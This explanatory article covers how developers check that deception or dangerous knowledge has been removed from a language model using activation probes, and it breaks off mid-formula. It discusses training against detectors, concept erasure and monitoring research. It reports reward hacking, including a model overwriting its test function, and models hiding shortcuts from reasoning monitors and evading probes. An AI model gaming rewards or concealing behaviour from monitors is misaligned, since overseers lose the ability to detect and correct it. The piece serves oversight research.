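# Checking that a behavior has been removed from an AI model when the check uses the model's own activations

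## How the same activations can guide an edit and judge its success

Developers sometimes need to remove something from a trained language model, such as a tendency to deceive or flatter users, or detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon. Many methods work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Developers then have to check that the removal worked, and they often use activations for this too. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize the unwanted behavior from the activations, then test whether the probe still recognizes it after the edit.

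If a probe no longer detects a behavior after an edit, the behavior may be gone, or the model may behave exactly as before but encode the behavior in parts of its activations that the probe does not use. The probe's result alone cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which the computation runs through a stack of layers. At every token the model keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that list:

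new activations = old activations + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the numbers at each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this running total (the "residual stream") as a channel that all the layers share. Information added by an early layer can stay available to later layers, and the same information can sit in several places, so an edit in one place may leave copies elsewhere. The three models in Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) have 8 to 12 billion parameters and 32 or 48 layers, with several thousand numbers per token at each layer.

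A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is another list, w, of the same length. The dot product w·h, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, measures how far an activation h extends along w. Researchers care about directions because many concepts seem to correspond to them. When a concept is present in the text, w·h is large, and adding w to the activations pushes the model's output toward the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Models are known to encode some concepts along a curved surface or across several interacting parts of the space, and a probe built on one direction can miss those concepts.

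### Probes, thresholds and AUROC

A linear probe computes a score, w·h + b, from the activations h, with w and the constant b learned from labeled examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a probe for deception from 306 true facts. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction that the assistant was honest and once after an instruction that it was deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact, so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely, and took the activations over what remained. They found the direction w in two ways. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The difference of means, a simpler method, subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other.

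Turning a probe's score into a yes or no requires a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a probe without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two deceptive texts score 3 and 1 and two honest texts score 2 and 0. The deceptive text scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe with an AUROC near 0 becomes a nearly perfect detector when its sign is flipped, so a value near 0 is not a sign of removal.

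AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Bajwa and Poesio preferred it to accuracy because no single threshold was comparable across their probes. But a probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the agent runs that contained falsification. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent.

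Judging an edit by the detection rate can also be misleading. If the edit lowers every score by the same amount, all the scores may fall below the old threshold, which makes the detection rate zero. But the AUROC would be unchanged, because the probe would still rank deceptive texts above honest ones as well as before.

### Edits that work on activations

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers and blocked the training signal from passing from the probe into the network, so that measuring the network could not change it. Later researchers used the directions that such probes find to change models.

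Concept erasure transforms activations so that a chosen class of predictors cannot recover a concept from them. For a single direction w, the simplest version subtracts from each activation the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, to strengthen or weaken a trait. This vector can be the weights of a probe or a difference of means.

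Both of these can work without retraining. Three other kinds of edit change the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. A developer can fine-tune the model (train it further) with a probe's score as a penalty or reward, so that training favors weights that produce lower or higher scores. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while a developer perturbs its activations to provoke bad behavior. Unlearning changes a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

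Changing a model's weights may also change how it represents a concept. This representation drift can happen even when training does not push the model to evade a detector. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one saved version of a model works less well on another, and that fine-tuning can rotate the directions that represent some features. It therefore matters whether a probe was trained before or after the edit. The developer trains an original probe before the edit and leaves it unchanged, and trains a fresh probe after the edit, on the edited model's activations.

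### Two forms of circular verification

Circular verification means confirming an edit with a detector that helped to make it, or that shares its data, direction or layer. The erasure formula above gives an extreme case. If the developer erases the direction w and then runs the original probe on the result, the dot product is w·h − w·h = 0, so the score is b for every text and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The subtraction guarantees this result even if w has nothing to do with deception, so the result gives no information about what the model will do.

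One form of circularity arises when training optimizes against the detector. Fine-tuning with a probe penalty adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the penalty. The penalty falls if the model stops deceiving, but also if it encodes the deception in a part of the activations to which the probe gives no weight. Training selects for a low score either way, so the final score can't show which change occurred. Something similar happens without a penalty when a developer tries twenty versions of an edit, keeps the one with the lowest probe score, and then cites that score as evidence of success. People disagree about whether developers should train against detectors at all.

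In the other form, the edit and the detector are separate but come from the same examples and layer. A developer might compute the difference of means between deceptive and honest examples at layer 14, subtract that direction, and then test with a logistic regression probe trained on the same examples at that layer. The edit wasn't optimized against this probe, but the probe still reflects any quirks of the examples. If all the deceptive ones involved role-play, the edit may have removed a marker of role-play, and the probe will show only that this marker is gone, while the model continues to lie in other circumstances. Testing at the same layer can also miss the behavior because later layers may use other information in the residual stream to rebuild what the edit removed at layer 14.

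If the edit and the check merely come from the same activations, the check's blind spots existed before the edit, and new examples or another layer may be enough to expose them. Optimizing against a detector is more worrying because it can create new blind spots, since training keeps rewarding any change that lowers the detector's score.

### A worked example with two numbers

In a toy example, a model's activations consist of two numbers, (a, b). The model acts as a sales assistant and lies about defects whenever the prompt promises a bonus for each sale. Before the edit, a is 1 on bonus prompts and 0 on ordinary prompts, b is always 0, and the model lies when a is 1. The original probe uses a as its score and has an AUROC of 1.

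In Case 1, the edit moves the signal from a to b. After the edit, a is 0 on every prompt, b is 1 on bonus prompts, and the model lies when b is 1. The original probe gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5 even though the lying has not changed. A penalty on a could produce this result because it does not penalize b. A new probe trained on both numbers would put its weight on b and reach an AUROC of 1.

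Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into thousands of features. They then removed groups of features while the model, under an instruction to answer deceptively, judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped only 6 percent, against 1 percent for random features, but it shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did. An edit can therefore have a large effect on a probe and a small one on behavior. Unlike in Case 1, no signal moved in this experiment, and it covers only one model and one task. Sadeghi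 and Becker found a related gap in all three of their models. The direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was different from the direction that best changed the output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

In Case 2 the edit cuts the link between signal and output. The activations don't change, so a is still 1 on bonus prompts, but the output no longer depends on a and the model describes defects honestly. Both probes have an AUROC of 1, so a developer who relied on them would conclude that the edit had failed, even though the model has stopped lying. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train a probe separately from the model, so its success shows that the activations contain some information but doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ordinary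 errors. On trials where a model had picked the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate.

Case 2 is a success if the aim was to stop the lying, but a failure if the aim was to remove dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge is still in the model and further training might connect it to the output again.

In Case 3 the signal really is gone, with a at 0 on every prompt, and the model never lies. But bonus prompts are longer than the others because they contain an extra sentence. Suppose b now tracks length, with a value of 0.9 on bonus prompts and 0.2 on the others, and the output does not depend on b. A fresh probe then uses length to separate the two groups perfectly. The developer could discover this by replacing the bonus sentence with an equally long sentence about the weather and testing the probe again.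 Its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Probes often succeed by detecting differences between the inputs themselves. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits. The probes' error rate fell from 8 percent to 2 percent as the images passed through layers with random weights, so a probe could do well on a network that had learned nothing. Text can reveal the answer more directly. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the instruction's activations from their deception probe because the instruction contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would have made detection trivial.

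| | Original probe (AUROC) | Fresh probe (AUROC) | Output test | Wrong conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1: signal moves to b, output follows b | 0.5 | 1 | Lies on every bonus prompt | From the original probe: the lying has stopped |
| Case 2: output stops using a | 1 | 1 | No lies | From either probe: the model still lies. From the output test: the information is gone |
| Case 3: signal gone, inputs differ | 0.5 | 1 | No lies | From the fresh probe: the signal survived the edit |

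The original and fresh probes give the same results in Case 1, where the edit failed, and Case 3, where it succeeded, so using both is not enough to show whether an edit worked. The output test distinguishes those two cases, but it does not distinguish Case 2 from Case 3. It also covers only the prompts tried, so a model that lies only under untested conditions would pass.

### The same error in brain imaging

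Statisticians knew a version of this problem long before anyone edited a language model. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes it in brain imaging as "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyze and then to analyze it. In one demonstration, volunteers looked at pictures of objects and performed one of two judgment tasks. The researchers used all the scans to pick out voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions. They then split the scans, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The same procedure produced equivalent results on random numbers, which contained no information about either. When the researchers chose the voxels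 without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the type of object. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis that used data twice in this way.

The remedy in neuroscience was to select on one set of data and test on another. Checking an edited model requires this too, but the detector must also be independent of the edit. Kriegeskorte and colleagues were dealing with chance patterns that appear in one set of measurements and don't recur in new ones. In Case 1, the model itself has changed, so a developer could run the original probe on a million new prompts and still get an AUROC of 0.5 while the model kept lying.

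## Deciding whether a detector may be used in training or only for the final check

A developer can use a deception detector to train deception out of a model, or to check after training whether any remains. Using it in training makes it less informative as a final check, and how much less depends on how the detector's score is used to update the model's weights.

### Six ways for a detector to influence a model

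The list runs from the most direct influence to the least.

1. Gradients pass through the detector. The developer adds a probe's score to the quantity that training minimizes and computes how each weight should change to lower it. For a linear probe with the score w·h + b, the derivative with respect to the activations is w itself, so training learns exactly which way to move the activations.
2. The developer retrains the detector inside the training loop, for example by fitting a new probe every 100 steps and penalizing the model with that one. Moving a signal out of one probe's reach helps only until the next probe finds it, so training favors activations that no such probe can read.
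3. The detector supplies a scalar reward. In reinforcement learning a model writes text, receives a single number for it, and becomes more likely to write text that earned high numbers. The detector contributes to the number but gives no hint of how the activations should change.
4. The detector filters training data. The developer discards the examples it flags and trains on the rest. Nothing penalizes the model for flagged text, but the model does learn from whatever the detector missed.
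5. The developer trains several models and keeps the one with the best score. No weight changes in response to the detector, so it can only select among differences that already exist.
6. The developer runs the detector once, on one finished model, and discards the model if it fails.

A developer could combine these influences by retraining a probe regularly and using it only as a reward. The methods may also rank differently in how much they harm other detectors. Training with gradients through one frozen probe might make a small change to the model that defeats that probe but not others. Using a probe as a reward might instead teach the model a way of writing that gets past many detectors at once.

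The same detector can also be used at different points on the list. *Steering RL Training* describes a setting in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, earned rewards for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that tested its solutions. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. The model learned the trick in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and then used it 79 percent of the time in evaluation. The researchers compared ways of using a monitor to prevent this, including penalizing the samples it flagged and leaving those samples out of training. A penalty rewards the model for not being flagged, whereas leaving flagged samples out only stops them from reinforcing the trick.

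### What a scalar reward leaves out

A short calculation shows why a reward is less direct than a gradient. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and R(y) the reward for that text. If the reward includes a probe's score on the model's own activations, both p and R depend on the weights. The expected reward is

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

with the sum running over all possible texts. By the product rule, its gradient with respect to the weights is

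∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇R(y)

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both sums are averages over texts that the model writes:

∇J = E[R ∇log p] + E[∇R]

The term E[R ∇log p] changes how likely each text is, in proportion to its reward. The term E[∇R] changes the reward itself, here by changing the activations behind a given text so that the probe gives it a better score. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, treat R as a fixed number for each text, so they drop E[∇R].

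Take the sales assistant from the earlier example and suppose it has two possible replies. An honest description of a product earns 0.4 and a lie earns 1, minus the probe's score on the lie, c. If the assistant lies with probability q, then

J = q(1 − c) + 0.4(1 − q)

The derivative with respect to q is 0.6 − c, and the derivative with respect to c is −q. At c = 0.9 the lie earns only 0.1, so training on q makes lying rarer. A policy-gradient method uses only the derivative with respect to q. If the developer also passes gradients through the probe, training lowers c as well. Once c drops below 0.6, the lie earns more than honesty, and training makes lying more common.

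Dropping E[∇R] therefore removes the direct pressure to write the same text with different activations, but the model can still learn to write different text. Suppose the assistant occasionally writes a third reply, which conceals the defect and talks about the customer's best interests, and the probe gives it a score of 0.2. This reply earns 0.8, more than the honest reply, so training makes it more likely each time it appears. This can happen without any change in the activations behind the reply, since the original model might have received the same low score for the same words.

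Representation drift is also still possible. In the toy calculation q and c are separate, but a real model uses the same weights to choose its words and to represent what they mean, so an update intended to change the words can also move c. If c drifts from 0.9 to 0.5, the derivative with respect to q changes from −0.3 to +0.1, and the penalty for lying no longer outweighs the gain. Experiments with probe rewards have produced both honest models and models that evade the probe, so the missing term alone does not make a probe reward safe.

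### Rejecting failed models and training against the test

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, published an example that separates the use of a detector in training from its use in a final test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells it in the course of a longer argument about when to train on detectors. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.)

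Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, but only 10 percent of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. But the test is easy to fool, because for any misaligned model that fails it, some small change to the weights produces a model that passes and is still misaligned.

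If the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model that passes is aligned. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass, along with 9 of the 90 misaligned models. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so the test raises the chance of alignment from 10 to 50 percent. The developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a pass.

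If the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, a misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass. Nearly all the misaligned models then pass along with the aligned ones, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. This figure is less certain than the 50 percent, which follows mathematically from the assumptions. It depends on a judgment about how training will change the models, because a penalty might also steer some of them toward alignment.

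Developers may not want to discard an expensive model because it failed one test, so they may adjust it and test again. Repeated testing gives a misaligned model more chances to pass. Suppose, in the example, that no adjustment changes whether the model is aligned, each retest is independent, and the developer stops at the first pass. Within five attempts, a misaligned model with a 10% chance of passing each test passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and an aligned model almost certainly passes.

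| Attempts allowed per model | Aligned models that pass, of 10 | Misaligned models that pass, of 90 | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 37% |
| 5 | 10 | 36.9 | 21% |
| 20 | 10 | 79.1 | 11% |

After twenty attempts, the test is barely more informative than one the developer trained against. Trying twenty new ideas would not weaken the test this way, because each new idea has its own chance of producing an aligned model. Each adjustment in this illustration only gives a misaligned model another chance to pass by luck. In practice, adjustments sometimes do fix a model. Retests also tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes lucky passes rarer than in the table.

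MacDermott's 50 percent depends on generous assumptions. If only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Using several detectors could raise that chance if their errors were independent. In the original example, a model that passes two independent tests of the same quality has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. However, detectors built from the same activations are unlikely to have errors that independent.

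The ideas may also succeed or fail together, since they come from one research community with shared assumptions. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20 percent of the ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. On average, 10 percent of the ideas still work. If alignment is easy, 69 percent of the models that pass are aligned. If it is hard, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a misaligned model that passes. The developer's overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is therefore 35 percent, compared with 50 percent if the ideas succeeded or failed independently. A long run of failures before the pass should lower it further.

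A third difficulty is that ordinary training already contains signals that resemble the test. Developers reward models for answers that people or other models judge to be honest, and training data may include descriptions of safety tests. A model can therefore learn to pass a test that nobody deliberately trained on. For this reason it is too simple to say that a detector is either in training or out of it. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

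odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training can change both factors on the right. If training on a detector made the final test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent, the developer would do better than MacDermott's 50 percent. But the developer could not learn from that test that the share had risen.

### The dispute over training on a model's internals

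In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly makes bad thoughts harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned this argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tools people use to inspect that process. He called breaking this rule the "Most Forbidden Technique". He reasoned that training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them, and that developers most need them to work when a model is misbehaving.

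Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, questioned this rule in February 2026, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his argument at length. All training for good behavior optimizes some imperfect measure of it, and a person's opinion of the final output is one such measure. Nanda saw no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. He thought the choice depended on facts that researchers had yet to establish. Some goals may also be easier to specify from a model's internals, such as getting it to do the right thing for the right reason and not only because it knows someone is watching.

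John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that outputs and internals are alike in this respect but draws the opposite conclusion. He objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because it rewards bad behavior that looks good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* answers that developers already train on such ratings and that current models are helpful and honest in most contexts, despite systematic faults such as overselling unfinished work. This is evidence about failures people can see, but much weaker evidence about the failures Wentworth has in mind, which the ratings miss.

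Another part of Nanda's case for research is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. If a model can do a task well only by deceiving, a probe penalty has to counteract the whole incentive to do the task well. If honest work earns nearly as much reward, evading the probe only has to be harder than being honest. The toy sales assistant loses 0.6 in reward by being honest, so a small drop in the probe's score on lies is enough to make lying worthwhile. If honesty earned 0.95, the score would have to fall almost to zero.

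Nanda worries more about training a model against a regularly retrained probe than against a frozen one. He expects that developers who train against a frozen probe can probably still fit a new one afterward, but regular retraining puts pressure on the model to have no representation of the concept that a probe could find. He concedes that retraining would probably make the method more effective at changing behavior, which gives developers a reason to do it.

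One argument for retraining the probe is that it then follows the concept as it moves, which leaves the model fewer easy ways to evade it and may make honesty the easier route. In the discussion below Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), a commenter proposed going further and recomputing the probe at every step, with gradients passing through the calculation that constructs it. The model could then not escape by rotating a direction, because the probe would rotate with it. The commenter acknowledged that the model could still encode the concept in a nonlinear way that a linear probe cannot read. Nanda's objection applies here too, because more rounds of retraining put more pressure on the model to use such an encoding, and a fresh linear probe after training could not read it either. Nanda ranks frozen probes above refreshed ones,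 but he wants researchers to test that judgment.

Bronson Schoen, another AI safety researcher, objected to Nanda's comparison between outputs and internals. Developers who train on outputs can still look for trouble in the written reasoning and then in the activations, but if they train on activations and the bad behavior disappears from view, they have no earlier stage left to check. He also expected companies to assume that a useful method does no damage until someone proves otherwise, when he thought they should assume the opposite. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that a nonlinear probe or a probe for a related concept may work where a linear probe has failed. Both agree that a developer needs a held-out detector, one that training and model selection have not used. They disagree about how likely an activation-based detector is to fill that role after training has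 targeted other activations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also wants a measure kept out of training, but he doesn't forbid training on any particular signal. He thinks developers may train on one measure of alignment as long as they keep another that they never train on, and never train on anything remotely similar to it. This avoids Mowshowitz's blanket rule, but it leaves developers to decide what counts as similar. Two detectors can be similar because they overlook the same misbehavior, or because both get worse when a model is trained against one of them. Two probes built from different training data might overlook different misbehavior and still both get worse when a model is trained against one.

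Byrnes accepts Yudkowsky's and Mowshowitz's argument against using a detector in straightforward training of language models, and calls the practice "almost definitely a very bad idea". But he thinks the human brain's design avoids the problem. People feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to their beliefs. In his account, beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain, and rewards change desires while predictions and observations change beliefs. The reward system reads beliefs but does not directly change them, so it creates no direct pressure to hide them.

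Policy-gradient training achieves part of this separation by dropping the term E[∇R], but language models have no separate store of beliefs, so reward updates change the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads. Commenters on Byrnes's post suggested building in the separation with gradient routing, which confines selected training updates to selected parts of a network. They also noted that nobody knows whether a competitive model can keep its desires in separate weights.

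In a correction a few days into the discussion, Byrnes noted that the reward could still reinforce undetected deception even with the separation in place. Suppose the beliefs already contain one plan to deceive that triggers the detector and another that doesn't. The reward won't create the second plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward will make it more likely next time. A plan that only partly avoids the detector could also get some reward, and the system could improve on it step by step. The third reply in the sales example exploits the same gap. Byrnes still thinks his design is worth studying because the reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs, but he doesn't claim that it would work.

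### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026 Google gave an example of a detector influencing a model by mistake. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the new model.

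According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

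A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in suspicious words could have been. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. If the number of shortcuts then grew by 26 percent, in line with the features of the solutions, 46 were silent and 80 were mentioned at the end. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fallen by only a tenth, while the drop in suspicious words would have looked like a large improvement.

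The penalty in this case applied to the model's text, not its activations. A model that stops writing about a shortcut can still compute it in its activations, which someone reading the text doesn't see. A penalty on a probe's score can't move a computation out of the activations, though it may move it to a part of them that the probe doesn't read. Google's figures are therefore direct evidence against penalizing written reasoning, but they apply to probes only by analogy.

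OpenAI had reported a similar problem in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*, which describes adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward for programming tasks. A little optimization produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with more optimization the model learned to hack without making its intent obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy, commenting on the experiment, pointed out that the monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could escape the penalty just by changing what it wrote. A monitor that also checked the code edits might have made honest work the easier option. An Anthropic experiment that trained a model to insert hidden flaws in code while evading monitors gives his argument some support. The model could use its reasoning to evade a monitor of the final code, or to persuade a monitor of the reasoning that the flaw was harmless.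 But when both monitors were used, reasoning no longer helped it insert flaws undetected.

Accidents of this kind have happened more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes another leading company for the same mistake. It also warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may push a model toward forms they are less likely to notice. Reserving a detector for the final check therefore depends on records of what each training run had access to, as well as on the developer's intentions.

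### Conditions for training on a detector

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors using some detectors in training and reserving others for the final check. The training detectors should be accurate and differ from one another, so that evading all of them is harder than behaving well. The reserved detectors should catch most of what the training detectors miss. If a reserved detector finds a problem, the developer can return to an earlier stage and try something else.

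Probes have an advantage over monitors of written reasoning when some detectors are used in training and others are kept for the final check. A developer can train probes on different examples and layers, hold some back, and fit new ones after training. If a penalty on the written reasoning moves a computation into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. People also rely on written reasoning because they can read it. Activations are unreadable without tools, so a probe penalty doesn't directly spoil something that auditors were reading. But it can still change the text, as in the third sales reply, and researchers don't yet know how often different probes fail together.

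A developer who detects a problem doesn't have to penalize it. The same author lists gentler responses, such as repairing a task that rewards cheating or discarding the samples in which the model cheated. Another is to train the model to reason about the principle it violated, in the hope that this also prevents violations the detector would miss. The author is more willing to train against careless work and reward hacking than against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims from its developers. The author thinks a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

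A numerical example shows why scheming calls for extra caution. Suppose a training method has a 30 percent chance of producing an aligned model, a 60 percent chance of producing a schemer that the detector catches, and a 10 percent chance of producing a schemer that it misses. If training against the detector removes every detectable schemer and leaves the ratio of the other two outcomes unchanged, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75 percent, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, to 25 percent.

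Training could also favor alignment over hidden scheming, for example because the lesson generalizes. Let R now stand for the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The chance of an undetectable schemer after training is then 1/(1 + R·A/S), and it is no higher than before only if

R ≥ 1 + W/A

In the example, R must be at least 3. If the detector had caught half as many schemers, with W at 0.3 and A at 0.6, an R of 1.5 would be enough. So the more often a detector catches schemers across separate training runs, the stronger the evidence a developer needs before training against it. A developer could try to estimate R by training against some detectors and measuring the result with others, but the estimate would be reliable only to the extent that the held-back detectors are independent of the ones used in training.

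## Erasing a concept from activations and testing with fresh probes

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a detector retrained throughout training gave a misleading final score. They wanted a network that could classify tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used the numbers for the main task, predicting either the sentiment of the tweet's deleted emojis or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The detector, called the adversary, was a second classifier that used the same numbers to predict the author's race, gender or age. Training made both classifiers more accurate, but it also adjusted the encoder to make the adversary fail.

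The race experiments used 166,000 training tweets, with race inferred from location and wording, and the gender and age experiments used 160,000. Each set had another 10,000 tweets for testing, and random guessing would be right half the time. On the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0 percent accuracy after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets, and the probe reached 56.0 percent. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results, with the adversary near 50 percent each time.

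| Main task | Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary in training | Fresh probe, adversary in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some information, but far less than its score suggested. The score measured a single classifier trained against an encoder that kept changing. Suppose the encoder stores race in the sign of one number and flips the sign whenever the adversary learns it. The adversary will be right about half the time, yet a new classifier trained on any frozen version of the encoder would be perfect. Real encoders may not behave this neatly, but the adversary's weights always reflect earlier versions of the encoder, while a fresh probe can train on the final version for as long as it needs.

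Overfitting does not explain the gap. Fresh probes still reached 58.1 to 64.3 percent accuracy on tweets from the adversary's training set, and the race probe's accuracy rose to 59.7 percent on 166,000 new tweets. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the race probe's accuracy to 54.8 percent on the original test tweets, but with ten adversaries the network could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should verify removal with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

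### Iterative nullspace projection

Training against an adversary is unstable and changes the whole encoder. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which transforms the network's activations without changing the network. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, then uses the simple formula from earlier to erase the direction of the classifier's weights from them. Another direction may still carry the concept, so INLP trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the erasure until new linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

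"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, using the 7,500 most male-associated and 7,500 most female-associated words along with neutral ones. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The researchers expected this, since INLP is only meant to defeat linear classifiers. A fresh linear probe is also a weak check on INLP, because the method keeps going until such probes fail.

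Each round removes at least one dimension, and many rounds can remove a lot of information unrelated to the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared INLP's 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference between the class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other words' neighborhoods less. The number of rounds also isn't a good measure of how much information was present, because it depends on the choice of coordinates (*Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates*, 2026).

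### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must do to defeat linear probes. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss the developer chooses. (The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Logistic regression uses a convex one.)

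They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If the classes have the same mean activation, a linear predictor gives them the same average score, so a constant prediction equal to that score does at least as well. For a yes-or-no concept Z, coded as 1 or 0 and present in a fraction p of the texts, the covariance with the i-th activation number is

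Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) (mean of Xᵢ when Z = 1 − mean of Xᵢ when Z = 0)

so equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between the concept and every coordinate.

Many transformations satisfy this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear transformation, with a constant term allowed, that satisfies it with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

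r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, which means it rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they have equal variance and no correlation with one another. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ converts that part back to the original coordinates, where the formula subtracts it from x. For a yes-or-no concept this usually reduces to

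r(x) = x − [v·(x − μ) / v·c] c

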